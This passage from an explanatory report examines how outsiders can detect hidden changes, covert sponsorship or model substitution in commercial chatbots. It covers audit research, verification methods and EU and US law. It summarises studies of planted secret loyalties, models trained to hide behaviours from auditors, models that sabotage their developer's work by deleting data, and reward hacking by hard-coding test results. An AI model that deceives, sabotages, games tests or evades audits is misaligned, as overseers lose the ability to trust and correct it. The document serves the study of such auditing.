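The researcher also partly narrowed down the cause. Turning off Google's adjustable safety filters hardly affected the results. OpenRouter lets customers choose between two routes that it labels Vertex and AI Studio, after two Google services. By the automatic count, the model complied with 27% of requests through the Vertex route and 2% through the AI Studio route, though both returned the same dated version label. Even under this label, the measured rate through OpenRouter also changed over time, from 57% at first to 19% twelve days later, though the later figure comes from a single run.

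The researcher declines to conclude that the routes used different weights or that either company deceived anyone. The results do not show that Google runs two versions, because OpenRouter assigns the route labels and customers cannot verify them. The gap could come from different hidden instructions or from something OpenRouter adds to requests before passing them on. In some refusals on the AI Studio route, the model cited a "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was not in the researcher's prompt. The model might have made up the rule, or a hidden layer of software might have supplied it.

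So the test showed a large difference in behaviour that depended on the choice of route, but did not identify the component responsible. A forgotten setting could produce the same numbers as Google deliberately selling a less safe model through a middleman. The study covers one model name and one gateway, so it also provides little evidence of how common such gaps are.

### Searching for a rare trigger

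The Gemini gap was easy to find because it affected nearly half of the requests. Anthropic expected Fable 5's hidden safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. If a fraction $p$ of requests triggers a behaviour, the chance that $n$ random requests include at least one that does is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Setting this to 95% and solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

For $p=0.0003$, that is about 10,000 requests, assuming they resemble real traffic. They would include three affected answers on average. The tester would need about 167,000 requests to collect 50 affected answers, enough to start comparing their quality with another model's.

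The tester must also recognise an affected answer, which can be hard. In Heineking and colleagues' work on covert ads, one small detector caught 1,785 of 1,904 ads in a reference set, but only 1,355 of 1,904 when different models had written them. If a tester recognised weakened answers at the second rate, 71%, the number of requests needed for a 95% chance of catching one would rise to about 14,000. False alarms are a bigger problem, as they are with rare ads. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would mix the three real cases with about 100 false ones.

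Targeted requests reduce these numbers enormously.

| Share of the tester's requests that trigger the behaviour | Requests needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.03% (random traffic) | about 10,000 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 50% | 5 |

But as with Fable 5's safeguard, the tester needs a suspicion to start from, and a vague one may not be enough.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured how much an auditor's prior knowledge helps in detecting a secret loyalty. They planted a loyalty to a particular politician in models of three sizes. It appeared in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it and almost never in others. They then tested five black-box auditing methods with fixed sets of prompts. Auditors who knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty never succeeded, and knowing what kind of conversation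 triggered it did not help. When auditors knew which politician the model favoured, the best method succeeded 17% of the time on one model, but many of the other combinations of method and model still found nothing.

The announced contract gives the journalist this sort of lead, because it suggests asking about brand B rather than any of the thousands of other brands.

Targeted questions can also create the behaviour the auditor is looking for. When an automated auditor knew both the politician and the trigger, the smallest unaltered model produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits, compared with 40% for the version with the planted loyalty. One remedy is to ask the same questions about other politicians. On the mid-sized model, the fixed prompts drew out the behaviour 18% of the time for the actual target of the loyalty and 4% to 8% of the time for four others. A tester who suspects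 favouritism towards brand B should also ask about brands A and C.

### The case for looking inside

Casper, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than a system's outputs, partly because black-box testers cannot study components separately and so may be unable to tell a filter's effect from the model's. The tester's choice of questions can also bias the results, and a provider able to recognise testers could answer them differently. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a system will behave, so some planted behaviours could in theory escape testing.

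One of their examples is sycophancy, or pandering to users' views. Black-box auditors can compare a model's answers to conservatives and liberals, but if they find no pandering, that result covers only the conversations they tried. With white-box access, they could check whether the model's internal activity contains any information about the user's politics. If it doesn't, the model is much less likely to pander on that basis in untested conversations.

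Casper and colleagues also recommend "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data, deployment details and internal test results. For the contract, this matters more than access to the weights. White-box access could help locate a preference for brand B that came from training, but it would not show who wanted it. A change record might identify the employee who altered the ranking code and the reason they gave.

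Developers worry that auditors would leak their models or trade secrets. The paper suggests letting auditors run their analyses remotely without being able to copy the weights, or having them work on site, as nuclear inspectors do.

### How often auditors find hidden aims

Since 2025, researchers have tested how much different kinds of access help auditors find an aim or behaviour planted in a model. In one test, the model had learned dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, because it believed that the program scoring its answers in training would reward them. Three of the four human teams discovered this shared motive.

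*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes how Anthropic later gave the task to AI agents. Single agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, so the company also tried pooling findings from many agents. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with a newer agent and their tool for turning activations into English.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a broader test of 56 models, each given one of 14 planted behaviours and trained not to confess to it. Their agent had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools, and an attempt counted as successful if any of its ten final guesses was right.

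| Audit | What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* | Chat, training data and internal activity; one agent | 13% |
| The same | The same tools; findings of many agents pooled | 42% |
| Anthropic's 2026 version of the game | Chat and other internal tools, but no training data | Under 3% |
| The same | Chat and activations turned into English, but no training data | 12–15% |
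| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat only | 35.5% |
| The same | Chat and the best black-box tool | 58.0% |
| The same, hardest group of models | Average over all sets of tools | 22.2% |

These rates are not directly comparable because the tasks and agents differ. The rates also depend on what counts as success. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), auditors knew they were looking for a hidden preference but not what it was. They got credit only for naming the specific preference, such as one for Fanta, and none for reporting that the model seemed biased. A regulator investigating brand B would need an answer that specific.

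Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their tool for describing a model's internal activity did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that auditing agents found, but it did help the agents connect a habit to the motive behind it. For example, an agent might get the model to put chocolate in an omelette, then find descriptions that mentioned known biases in the scoring program.

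The agents sometimes did worse when they had more data to search. Those that could search only the data from the first stage of training often found the revealing documents almost immediately. Agents that could also search the later training data did less well because they mostly searched the later data.

The results from AuditBench challenge Casper and colleagues, since the best black-box tools beat every tool that used the models' internal activity. Internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models and did little or nothing on other groups. None of them helped the agent find one planted behaviour, which was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. With a black-box tool that had the models write users' messages, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two of the models, because the imaginary users kept claiming to work at Anthropic.

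This does not show that ordinary outside testing works, however. The best black-box tools made a model continue raw text, write the user's side of the conversation or begin its answer with words chosen by the tester, which chatbot apps generally do not allow. The planted behaviours were also distinct additions to otherwise normal models, whereas a slant in a commercial chatbot might be more diffuse. And AuditBench did not test access to documents, the part of Casper and colleagues' case that bears most on purpose.

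Agents often had the relevant evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis. One model had learned to cheat at programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. An internal tool indicated the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, they read descriptions of a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but concluded that it was sycophantic.

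Hidden behaviours are easier to detect when testers can compare the model with a clean earlier version. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) notes that existing methods generally require testers to know in advance which behaviour to look for. The paper's own method does not require this, but it does need a clean reference model, which only the provider of a commercial chatbot has.

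### How far to trust automated auditors

Automated auditors are attractive for finding rare behaviour because they can hold thousands of conversations. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested one on five versions of Claude. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, but had not learned to hide it. The auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts. A human researcher read its reports and the most suspicious transcripts, and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

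The automated auditor's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but those transcripts got lost among thousands of others, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The same could happen in an audit of shopping advice. If a chatbot favours brand B only with customers who mention carpets, a summary of all its recommendations may look normal.

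An auditor's scores also depend on the background material it receives. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) studied Petri, a tool in which one AI model, the auditor, invents situations for a target model and other models grade the results from 1 to 10. The researchers tested for reward hacking, here meaning the use of unintended workarounds on impossible programming tasks. When they gave the auditor a real software project to draw on, the average score in one pairing of auditor and target fell from 4.8 to 1.3. When they gave it records of the target's earlier behaviour on a related benchmark, the score in another pairing rose from 1.7 to 6.1. A short description of that benchmark, without the records, produced most of the increase.

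Someone comparing these scores could easily think the model had changed, although it was the same each time. Audits from before and after the contract are comparable only if the auditor, its instructions and its background material stay the same. The researchers found no consistent effect on sycophancy or compliance with harmful requests, so the problem may be worse for some behaviours than for others.

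These tools are improving, including at detecting behaviour close to self-preference. Anthropic's 2025 agent for measuring behaviour had trouble with subtle self-promotion, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*. In 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent reliably identified self-promotion through ordinary conversation, though in different models.

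### When behaviour is enough

Customers and regulators do not always need to know the cause or purpose of a harmful change. If a chatbot steers customers to a flight that costs nearly twice as much as an equivalent one, they lose money whatever the reason. It would be fair to make the provider stop, and perhaps compensate them, before anyone has explained how it happened.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, partly because the results of black-box tests reflect how a system would behave in practice. Documents may not reflect this, since a system prompt can be neutral while the chatbot favours one brand because of its training data.

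A remedy based on behaviour also leaves the provider's staff to find the cause, which they are best placed to do because they can see the prompts and ranking code. A regulator could require that a brand's chance of recommendation not depend on whether its maker has a contract, and the staff would have to work out how to comply. Testers should then use new questions to check the result, because Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who trains a model on the failures auditors found may leave the underlying problem in place.

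This approach is weaker where nobody knows what a good answer is. If brand B has improved, a 35% share may be better advice than 24%, and an order to restore the old share would harm customers. Behaviour alone can justify a remedy where there is a standard outside the model, such as price, safety or equal treatment of brands with and without contracts.

Purpose still matters for punishment. A model might recommend brand B because a supplier's data was faulty or because the provider had secretly promised to favor the brand. The recommendations could be identical and need the same correction, but only the secret promise would justify a heavy fine. A regulator would need the provider's records or a witness to tell which had happened.

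## Ways to prove which model is being served

Outside testers have to infer from a chatbot's answers whether the system has changed. A provider could settle part of that question by proving what it is running. A claim about the served system is verifiable if an outsider can check it without trusting the provider. For example, customers could verify the claim "We didn't change the model this week" if they had evidence that the provider couldn't have produced after changing the model.

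Few claims about commercial chatbots meet this standard. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a study from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, reviewed the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies. To pass, a provider had to name the exact version it had evaluated, show customers which version was answering them, and explain which changes in behaviour would make it re-evaluate the system or narrow its earlier safety claims. None of the 13 met all three requirements.

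The study also ran four small probes of safety responses that redirect the user without refusing, differences between endpoints offering DeepSeek V3, differences between languages within one deployment, and behaviour in repeated tests over 30 days. Behaviour could vary in all four respects. Some of this variation need not involve any change, since a model may behave differently in two languages. But the researchers could not clearly attribute the variation to a cause, because no public document tied the systems to an evaluated version.

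*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies model substitution, in which a provider covertly uses a different model from the one it advertises. The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their quantized versions, but these were right only 49% to 52% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Asking the model what it was didn't help much either, because a system prompt could tell it to claim to be Llama. Statistical tests do better, but a provider can undermine them by mixing in answers from the advertised model or by recognising a tester's questions. The researchers therefore looked at proofs that rely on secure hardware.

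### Version labels, change logs and published prompts

The easiest option is for the provider to describe what it is running. Abraham and Bucknall found that eight of nine model developers keep a public change log, though these logs cover new models and prices better than changes to existing models. Only two developers explicitly flag changes that affect safety. Anthropic came closest to linking its tests to a version that customers can request. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company says it evaluated the final released version, but some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

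A notice in the product, like the one in Fable 5's revised safeguard, tells users about a particular answer, but it is still the provider's own statement.

Published system prompts have the same weakness. An outsider can't confirm that the prompt in use is the one the company described, or that no other software adds instructions to it. This was true when old instructions returned to Grok in July 2025, two months after xAI began publishing its prompts, and it is true of the edit to claude.ai's prompt mentioned in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5. *The name is not the model* compared two routes to one Gemini model and had the same problem with the "STRICT REFUSAL" rule, which came up in about one refusal in ten on one route.

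These disclosures take little more than staff time to produce, but the customer has to trust the provider completely. They are still worth having, because a company that publishes a false change log takes a bigger risk than one that publishes nothing. An employee or a regulator could later contradict the log.

### Signed public logs

A stronger method identifies software by its hash, a short string calculated from a file. Changing a single character of the file gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a hash and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at the other 15 companies they studied. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the file that the hash identifies.

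Apple removes much of that reliance in Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the procedure:

1. Apple adds the hashes of each software release to a public log. It can add entries but cannot remove one without detection.
2. It publishes the software itself within 90 days, or once relevant updates are available if that is sooner, so that researchers can inspect it.
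3. Each server's security hardware measures the code that the server loads, and the server presents signed evidence of the result.
4. The user's device compares this evidence with the log and encrypts its request so that only servers running a listed release can read it.

A server with unlisted software therefore can't answer requests. Apple also makes it hard to single out individual users. A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address, and the equipment that assigns requests to servers doesn't receive the sender's identity. The listed software could still treat certain questions differently, but researchers could look for a rule that does this in the published files.

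In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the service would also run on Google's computers, with Nvidia and Intel chips. At least two independent vendors vouch for the software of any component that could leak user data. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over the summer.

A log shows which software a server is running, but not whether that software is sound. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a path traversal flaw in Private Cloud Compute that could have been present on a server that matched the log. The flaw let a specially written file name reach outside the folder it was supposed to stay in. According to *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026), an attacker could have used it to write files with full administrator rights and redirect data about the system's operation.

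### Attestation by secure hardware

The signed evidence in Apple's third step is an attestation. Other providers could offer attestations using commercial chips that isolate a program from the rest of the computer. The customer's software sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with hashes of the loaded program and model. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the hashes against a published list. The random number stops the provider from replaying an old attestation. The customer must also encrypt the question to a key inside the attested machine, or the provider could attest one machine and answer from another.

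Secure mode adds fairly little overhead. On Nvidia's H100 chip, Cai and colleagues found that it reduced throughput by about 3% under load and increased the time to the first token by 9% to 16%. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites a higher overhead of about 20% for the same chip, and notes that companies using Google's or Amazon's own AI chips might have to redesign their systems.

The customer must trust the chip's manufacturer and the isolation software. Physical security matters too, because the provider being checked often has the machine in its own building. *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, an article from the consultancy noze, notes that Nvidia's declared protection for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

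An attestation also covers only what the chip measures. If the provider adds "prefer brand B" to a user's question before it reaches the secure machine, the attestation will still correctly report the usual weights. It covers the system prompt, router and filters only if they are inside the measured area.

### Recomputing an answer

A checker can also run the same question through a trusted copy of the model and compare the two answers. Sampling and rounding usually make the answers differ even when the provider is serving the model it claims to serve. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes most of that difference by having the provider and the checker share a random seed, a number from which both computers generate the same "random" values.

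For each possible token $i$, the software adds a random value $g_i$, scaled by the temperature $T$, to the logit $z_i$ and picks the token with the highest total. The checker feeds the provider's whole answer through the trusted copy and calculates, for each token,

$$\delta=(z_{\hat t}+T g_{\hat t})-(z_{t}+T g_{t})$$

where $t$ is the token the provider returned and $\hat t$ is the one the checker would have picked. If they are the same, $\delta$ is zero.

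In the vacuum cleaner example, brands A, B and C have logits of 2, 1 and 0. If the temperature is 1 and the shared random values are 0.3, 1.1 and 0.5, the totals are 2.3, 2.1 and 0.5, so an honest system recommends brand A. If the provider has secretly added 0.5 to brand B's logit, B's total rises to 2.6 and the system recommends B instead. The checker, using the original logits, finds that B's total is 0.2 below A's. Rounding normally changes the choice only when two totals are almost equal, so the gaps from honest systems are mostly small. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the range found on honest hardware.

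Over 98% of tokens matched exactly in the researchers' tests, and 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization with near-perfect accuracy. Smaller deviations were harder to detect. For one Qwen model, the basic test could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when it also had to allow for different types of chip.

Checking tokens this way requires no extra computation from the provider, and the checker can process a finished answer faster than the model wrote it. But the checker needs the weights, the settings and the complete input, including any hidden system prompt. For a commercial chatbot, the checker would probably have to be an auditor whom the provider trusts with its secrets and the public trusts to report honestly. The provider also must not be able to choose the seed, because it could try different seeds until one produced brand B.

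A related method compares compressed records of the model's internal activity and can detect 4-bit quantization from two tokens. It checks the model's calculations but not how the provider chose the words, so a dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the genuine model and submit the resulting record.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers it used. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string that fixes them without disclosing them. It then expresses the model's arithmetic as equations and proves that the committed weights, applied to the given input, produce the given output.

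Checking a proof takes much less work than repeating the calculation. Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of very long sums. A technique called sumcheck checks a sum of $2^n$ terms in $n$ rounds, so a sum of about a billion terms needs only 30. The checker issues a random challenge in each round, and a provider with a false total would almost certainly fail the check. For other operations, the provider proves that every input-output pair it used is in a table of permitted pairs.

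Producing the proof is the slow part. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that the zkLLM system takes 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. A newer system, DeepProve, proves whole answers at 86 tokens a minute, but for a model with only 270 million weights. The company Attestable reports 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on a single H100, which would be fast enough for a chatbot. But noze found that, as of August 12, 2026, Attestable had not released anything that would let outsiders rerun the benchmark and had not said which proof system it used.

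Providers can give weaker guarantees in far less time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all of the model's internal activity and then reveals selected parts. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove inference for a 7-billion-weight model. The faster method relies on both cryptography and the assumption that different models produce distinguishable internal activity.

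With a full proof, the customer has to trust only the mathematics and the software that implements it, not a chip maker or an auditor. Someone still has to establish that the committed weights are the ones that passed the safety tests.

### Proving a random sample

A provider does not have to prove every answer. In Guo and colleagues' design, the provider publishes a commitment to its model and sends, with each response, a commitment to a small record of how that response was computed. An auditor asks questions that look like any other customer's. After the provider has answered, the auditor reveals its identity and demands proofs.

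As in the search for a rare trigger, an auditor needs about $3/p$ attempts for a 95% chance of catching the provider. Here $p$ is the fraction of requests on which the provider cheats, multiplied by the chance that a proof exposes a bad answer. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests and a proof has a 1% chance of exposing a bad answer, $p$ is 0.001 and the auditor needs about 3,000 audits. Keeping the records reduced throughput by 1% or less. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, but a large provider could produce a few thousand of them. The prototype produced its proofs inside a secure processor, so it still relied on trusted hardware.

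The 10% assumption makes sense for a provider trying to save money, since using a cheaper model for a handful of requests saves little. It doesn't suit hidden safeguards or sponsorship. At the 0.03% of traffic that Anthropic expected Fable 5's original safeguard to affect, the same formula gives about a million audits. A provider paid to favour brand B could also profit from altering only a few valuable conversations, even if this saved no computation.

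| Method | What an outsider can establish | Cost to the provider | Whom or what to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, change logs, published prompts | What the provider claims to run | Mostly staff time | The provider |
| Apple's signed log | The server runs a listed release | Special servers and software | The chip makers, and Apple's handling of the hardware |
| Attestation | A genuine chip loaded particular software | About 3% to 20% on an H100 | The chip maker, and no physical tampering |
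| Recomputation | The answer fits a trusted copy of the model | None for checking tokens | Whoever holds the copy |
| Cryptographic proof | The committed model produced the output | Often minutes per answer | The mathematics and the proof software |
| Random proofs | No large-scale substitution | 1% of throughput or less, plus the proofs | The auditor and the proof method |

Most of these methods need the provider's cooperation. *From Models to Services* (2026) reviewed defences against substitution and found only one that a customer could use alone, a statistical test. Karvonen and colleagues add that customers can recompute answers from downloadable models by setting the temperature to zero. Neither method helps much with a closed model if the provider doesn't want to prove which model it is serving.

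### The same model on Monday and Tuesday

Suppose a provider publishes signed hashes of its weights, system prompt, filters and ranking code. Tuesday's hashes match Monday's, so customers can be confident that none of these parts has changed. But the system prompt has included "prefer brand B" since the product launched, and brand B gets 35% of the recommendations on both days. The hashes are accurate, but they don't reveal this bias. A cryptographic proof would only add that the provider had calculated the biased recommendation correctly.

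Proving which model is being served therefore doesn't prove that it behaves well, but it does make other evidence more useful. If brand B's share had risen from 24% on Monday to 35% on Tuesday with the hashes unchanged, investigators could rule out changes to the weights, prompt and code. They would look instead at what the record doesn't cover, such as new product data from a supplier.

A fixed identity also keeps an earlier audit valid. Suppose an auditor reads the system prompt in March, collects 20,000 shopping recommendations, finds no favouritism and publishes the hashes of the system it examined. A customer whose software receives the same hashes in June can rely on the March result. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that an audit of a device's built-in software applies to a file with a particular hash, whereas the name of a hosted model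 currently refers to a configuration that can change.

When the hashes change, the audit no longer covers the system, even if the update looks harmless. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, also from ICML 2026, argues from theory and experiments that black-box tests cannot reliably show whether a model will stay aligned after an update. Even without an update, the March audit has limits, because the auditor may have asked the wrong questions or missed a rule that takes effect only in June.

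### Secrets, urgent fixes and constant updates

Providers can reasonably treat their weights and prompts as trade secrets, but that is a poor reason to withhold proof that they haven't changed, because a commitment doesn't disclose what it identifies. A rival could guess likely versions of a short system prompt and test each one against the hash, so the provider should add a long random number to the prompt before calculating the hash. The provider can later show the prompt and the number to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, and the auditor can confirm that they match the published hash. The auditor could still leak the prompt, and a public log reveals how often a company updates its product.

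A provider can release an urgent security fix without waiting for an audit, log its hash and explain it later. Apple's 90-day limit leaves time to repair a flaw before publishing the software that contains it. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a system in which engineers never alter a released filter. They add each urgent patch as a new version alongside the old ones, which also makes it easy to return to an earlier version. Customers would see that the system had changed since its last audit, but this need not alarm them.

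Constant updating is a more serious problem, because nobody can fully audit a product that changes several times a day. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring a full re-evaluation after a large shift in capabilities or refusals, new documentation after a measurable drift in behaviour, and a logged disclosure after an edit to a component such as the prompt or router. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrative, and companies might learn to stay just below them.

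Even this scheme assumes that there are separate versions to compare. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* considers models that keep learning while they serve users. A provider could freeze such a model at intervals and log each frozen version, but this would sacrifice some of the learning. Without frozen versions, the hash of the weights would change after every update, and an unchanged record could show only that the provider was still using the same learning procedure.

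## What the law lets regulators and researchers inspect

The fourth premise of the argument from opacity is that users, rivals and regulators can discipline only what they can detect. The law can make changes detectable without testing. It can require a provider to tell users about a change or report it to a regulator, and it can let officials demand documents and question staff. A provider that expects to be exposed in one of these ways has a reason to behave even when nobody is testing its model's answers.

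How much this helps depends on the change. Suppose the provider's contract with the maker of brand B is secret. Staff add a line to the system prompt, and the brand's share of vacuum cleaner recommendations rises by 11 percentage points, but users see no mention of the contract on the screen.

### What providers must tell users

The European Union rule that best fits this case is in a consumer law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Since 2022, the directive's list of practices that are always unlawful has included showing consumers search results without clearly disclosing that somebody paid for a product's higher position. Payment can be indirect, such as a larger commission on each sale, and the directive's definition of ranking doesn't depend on the technology used.

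The provider could argue that a sentence in a conversation is not a search result. This argument is weak if the chatbot searched the web for products, but stronger if the model answered from its weights alone. A more general rule in the same directive forbids hiding the commercial purpose of a practice, but an authority relying on it must also show that the omission was likely to affect consumers' decisions. Neither rule clearly covers a provider that favours its own products, because nobody has paid for the position.

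A second directive, 2019/770 on digital content and services, covers changes during a contract. Under Article 19, a business may alter a continuing service beyond what is needed to keep it up to standard only if the contract allows this and gives a valid reason, the change costs the consumer nothing extra, and the business informs the consumer clearly. If the change harms the consumer's use of the service more than slightly, the business must also give reasonable advance notice in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The consumer may then cancel free of charge within 30 days of receiving the notice or of the change, whichever is later. The directive also covers many people who provide personal data instead of paying, so it probably protects users of free chatbots.

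Article 19 clearly fits a cut in ChatGPT's thinking time, which is part of what subscribers pay for. It is less certain that a court would regard a preference for brand B as more than a minor harm. The remedy is also modest, because someone who bought the wrong vacuum cleaner could only cancel their chatbot subscription. But if the provider never tells customers about the change, the 30-day period for cancelling arguably never starts, so they could still cancel when they found out.

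The AI Act adds little here. Its Article 50, which began to apply on August 2, 2026, is meant to help people recognise when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at synthetic content (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A provider can comply by telling users that they are talking to a chatbot, without telling them that the model has recently changed.

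The United States has no general duty to announce changes to a service, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices. Under its long-standing test, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choices. The FTC's 2015 policy statement on disguised advertising adds that an ad can deceive people about its source even when every claim in it is true. This matters for chatbots because Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about the flights from the models they told to favour a sponsor. In 2013, FTC staff told search companies that they should distinguish paid results from ordinary ones whatever form search took, and that a voice assistant should disclose paid results aloud.

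A chatbot provider that secretly sold rankings in its answers could face a case like the FTC's against LendEDU, a website comparing student loans and other financial products. The FTC accused LendEDU of selling higher rankings while telling readers that they were objective, and in 2020 LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 to settle. OpenAI has promised that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, so if it secretly sold rankings, the FTC could point to a plainly false statement. If a provider had made no such promise, the case would depend on what customers reasonably assume about a chatbot's advice.

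### What providers must tell regulators

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date and, on request, give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Providers of the most advanced models must also report serious incidents and assess and reduce "systemic risks", the large-scale dangers that come with the most powerful capabilities.

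A voluntary code of practice gives companies a way to meet these duties, and most of the leading developers have signed it. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model before release and update it as risks change, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). An update is due when something materially undermines the company's case that the risks are acceptable, such as further training or new tools that make the model more capable. For a company's most capable models, an update is also generally due at least every six months. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code requires a full new risk assessment in these circumstances.

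European law requires companies to report some changes made after release. But the chapter applies to models, not systems, although companies are supposed to take foreseeable surrounding software into account. The line about brand B would not make the model better at designing weapons or breaking into computers, and neither would a shorter thinking time or a bug that made Claude forget its reasoning. A fall in quality usually makes a model less dangerous in this sense.

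Incident reports have a similar limit because they are required only for serious incidents, which under the Act means something like a death, major damage to property, or a breach of fundamental rights. A biased recommendation would not usually qualify. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and include the root cause and corrective action. They must also look for incidents in press reports and research papers and let users report them.

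American state laws on frontier developers have a similar focus. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law focuses on catastrophes, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. New York's similar RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027.

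A June 2026 federal executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models for up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Examining a model before release can't reveal changes the company makes to the system prompt afterwards.

### Powers to look inside

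Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate providers of general-purpose models, demand documents, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can also evaluate the models themselves. *Article 92* (European Commission) allows this when the documents a company has supplied are insufficient to judge whether it is complying with the EU AI Act, or when the Commission needs to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

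In July, the Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out what access to a model can include: the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access that employees have. Officials may inspect and modify the system's state while they use it. They can also make the provider turn off logging of their activity where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Without those logs, the provider would find it harder to recognise a test and behave better during it.

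An evaluation under Article 92 concerns the model. Another set of powers, introduced by the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), concerns the chatbot built around it. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for enforcing the Act on most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT and the Claude app. It may:

- order a company to give it access to the system and explain how it works
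- order the company to keep documents and data
- enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff
- impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company cooperates

These powers let officials obtain evidence that outside tests cannot supply. An official could find the line about brand B, ask who wrote it and read the messages leading up to it. The AI Office can use many of these powers after a complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation. Most of the people who build the leading chatbots work in the United States, where the AI Office cannot carry out on-site inspections, but orders for access and documents would still apply to their employers.

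However, the AI Office enforces the AI Act, which does not require honest rankings. The Act does ban manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the exploitation of people's age, disability or economic situation, where these distort decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. That ban might cover a chatbot that steered people in financial trouble towards payday loans, as models did in Maier and colleagues' experiment, but almost certainly not one that steered them towards a slightly worse vacuum cleaner. The Digital Omnibus also lets the AI Office use information collected under these powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. If its inspectors came across the brand B contract while looking for something else, they apparently could not pass it to a consumer authority for use in a hidden-advertising case.

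National consumer authorities have weaker technical powers but a much more suitable rule to enforce. In cross-border cases, EU law lets them demand documents, inspect premises and make test purchases under a false identity. They or the courts can also require a business to prove its factual claims, and can treat a claim as false if the proof is inadequate. An authority could therefore ask a provider to prove its claim that payments never affect its model's answers, without first showing that they do.

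The FTC can compel documents and testimony when it suspects deception. It can also order companies to answer questions for a general study, even when it doesn't suspect wrongdoing. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. The FTC could study commercial influence on recommendations the same way, by asking every large provider for its contracts and ranking instructions.

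### Who could act on the brand B contract

| Law | Must the provider tell users? | Who could investigate or sue? | What could start a case? |
|---|---|---|---|
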